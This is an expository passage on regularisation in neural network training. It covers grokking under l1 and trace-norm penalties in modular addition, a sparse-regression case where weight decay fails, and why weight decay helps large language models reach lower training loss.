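Penalties other than weight decay can also produce grokking. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) trained a network on 40% of the pairs in addition modulo 97. An $\ell_1$ penalty on the weights and a trace-norm penalty had the same effect as weight decay. They prove that, under certain conditions, the delay before the network generalises is inversely proportional to the learning rate times the strength of the penalty. Once the training loss is nearly zero, each step moves the weights by an amount proportional to that product, so if the product is ten times smaller, training takes ten times as many steps.

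With the $\ell_1$ penalty, the ordinary parameter norm rose while the network learned to generalise, so grokking does not require that norm to fall. The representation cost did not necessarily rise as well, because the parameter norm can also grow when the layers become unbalanced.

In a linear model, Notsawo and colleagues found a case where weight decay leads to the wrong solution. The task is to recover 100 unknown numbers, only five of them non-zero, from 30 random measurements. With a very weak $\ell_1$ penalty, the model first fits the measurements and much later finds the right numbers. With weight decay and large initial weights, the model never finds the right numbers, but its error on new data still drops suddenly after a delay. The error drops because weight decay shrinks the large initial weights.

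Further training with weight decay would provably not help, because the minimum-norm fit loses much of the signal, as in the earlier example of sparse regression.

This failure is consistent with the gauge account. In a single linear layer, weight decay penalises the squares of the coefficients, which is a poor match for a sparse target. In a two-layer ReLU network, the same penalty on the weights acts as an $\ell_1$ penalty on neurons. Notsawo and colleagues also found that deeper linear networks could recover sparse vectors without any explicit penalty. Test error depends on which norm on functions the training favours and whether the true function is small in that norm, and the length of the weight vector is an unreliable guide to either.

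### Weight decay in large language models

Language models often train on each passage of text only once. The loss on a new passage, measured before the model trains on it, therefore estimates the loss on unseen text. Training and test loss are almost equal, so any benefit of weight decay must come from helping the optimiser reach a lower loss. D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and others reached this conclusion in their 2024 paper *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, where they found that weight decay lowers the training loss of language models and makes training more stable.

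Step sizes probably account for some of this. Transformers contain normalisation layers, so weight decay can keep the effective steps from shrinking as the weights grow. The exact equivalence with a learning-rate schedule does not hold for transformers, because some of their weights are not scale-invariant and Adam and its variants rescale the gradients.

A model that trains on the same text many times can overfit, and weight decay can then also improve generalisation. The two results on limited text in the first section show this, but the improvement could come from the step sizes instead of a smaller function norm. To test this, one could train a second model without weight decay and raise its learning rate so that its weights change direction as fast as they do with weight decay. If the second model overfitted just as little, the small weights would not explain the improvement.
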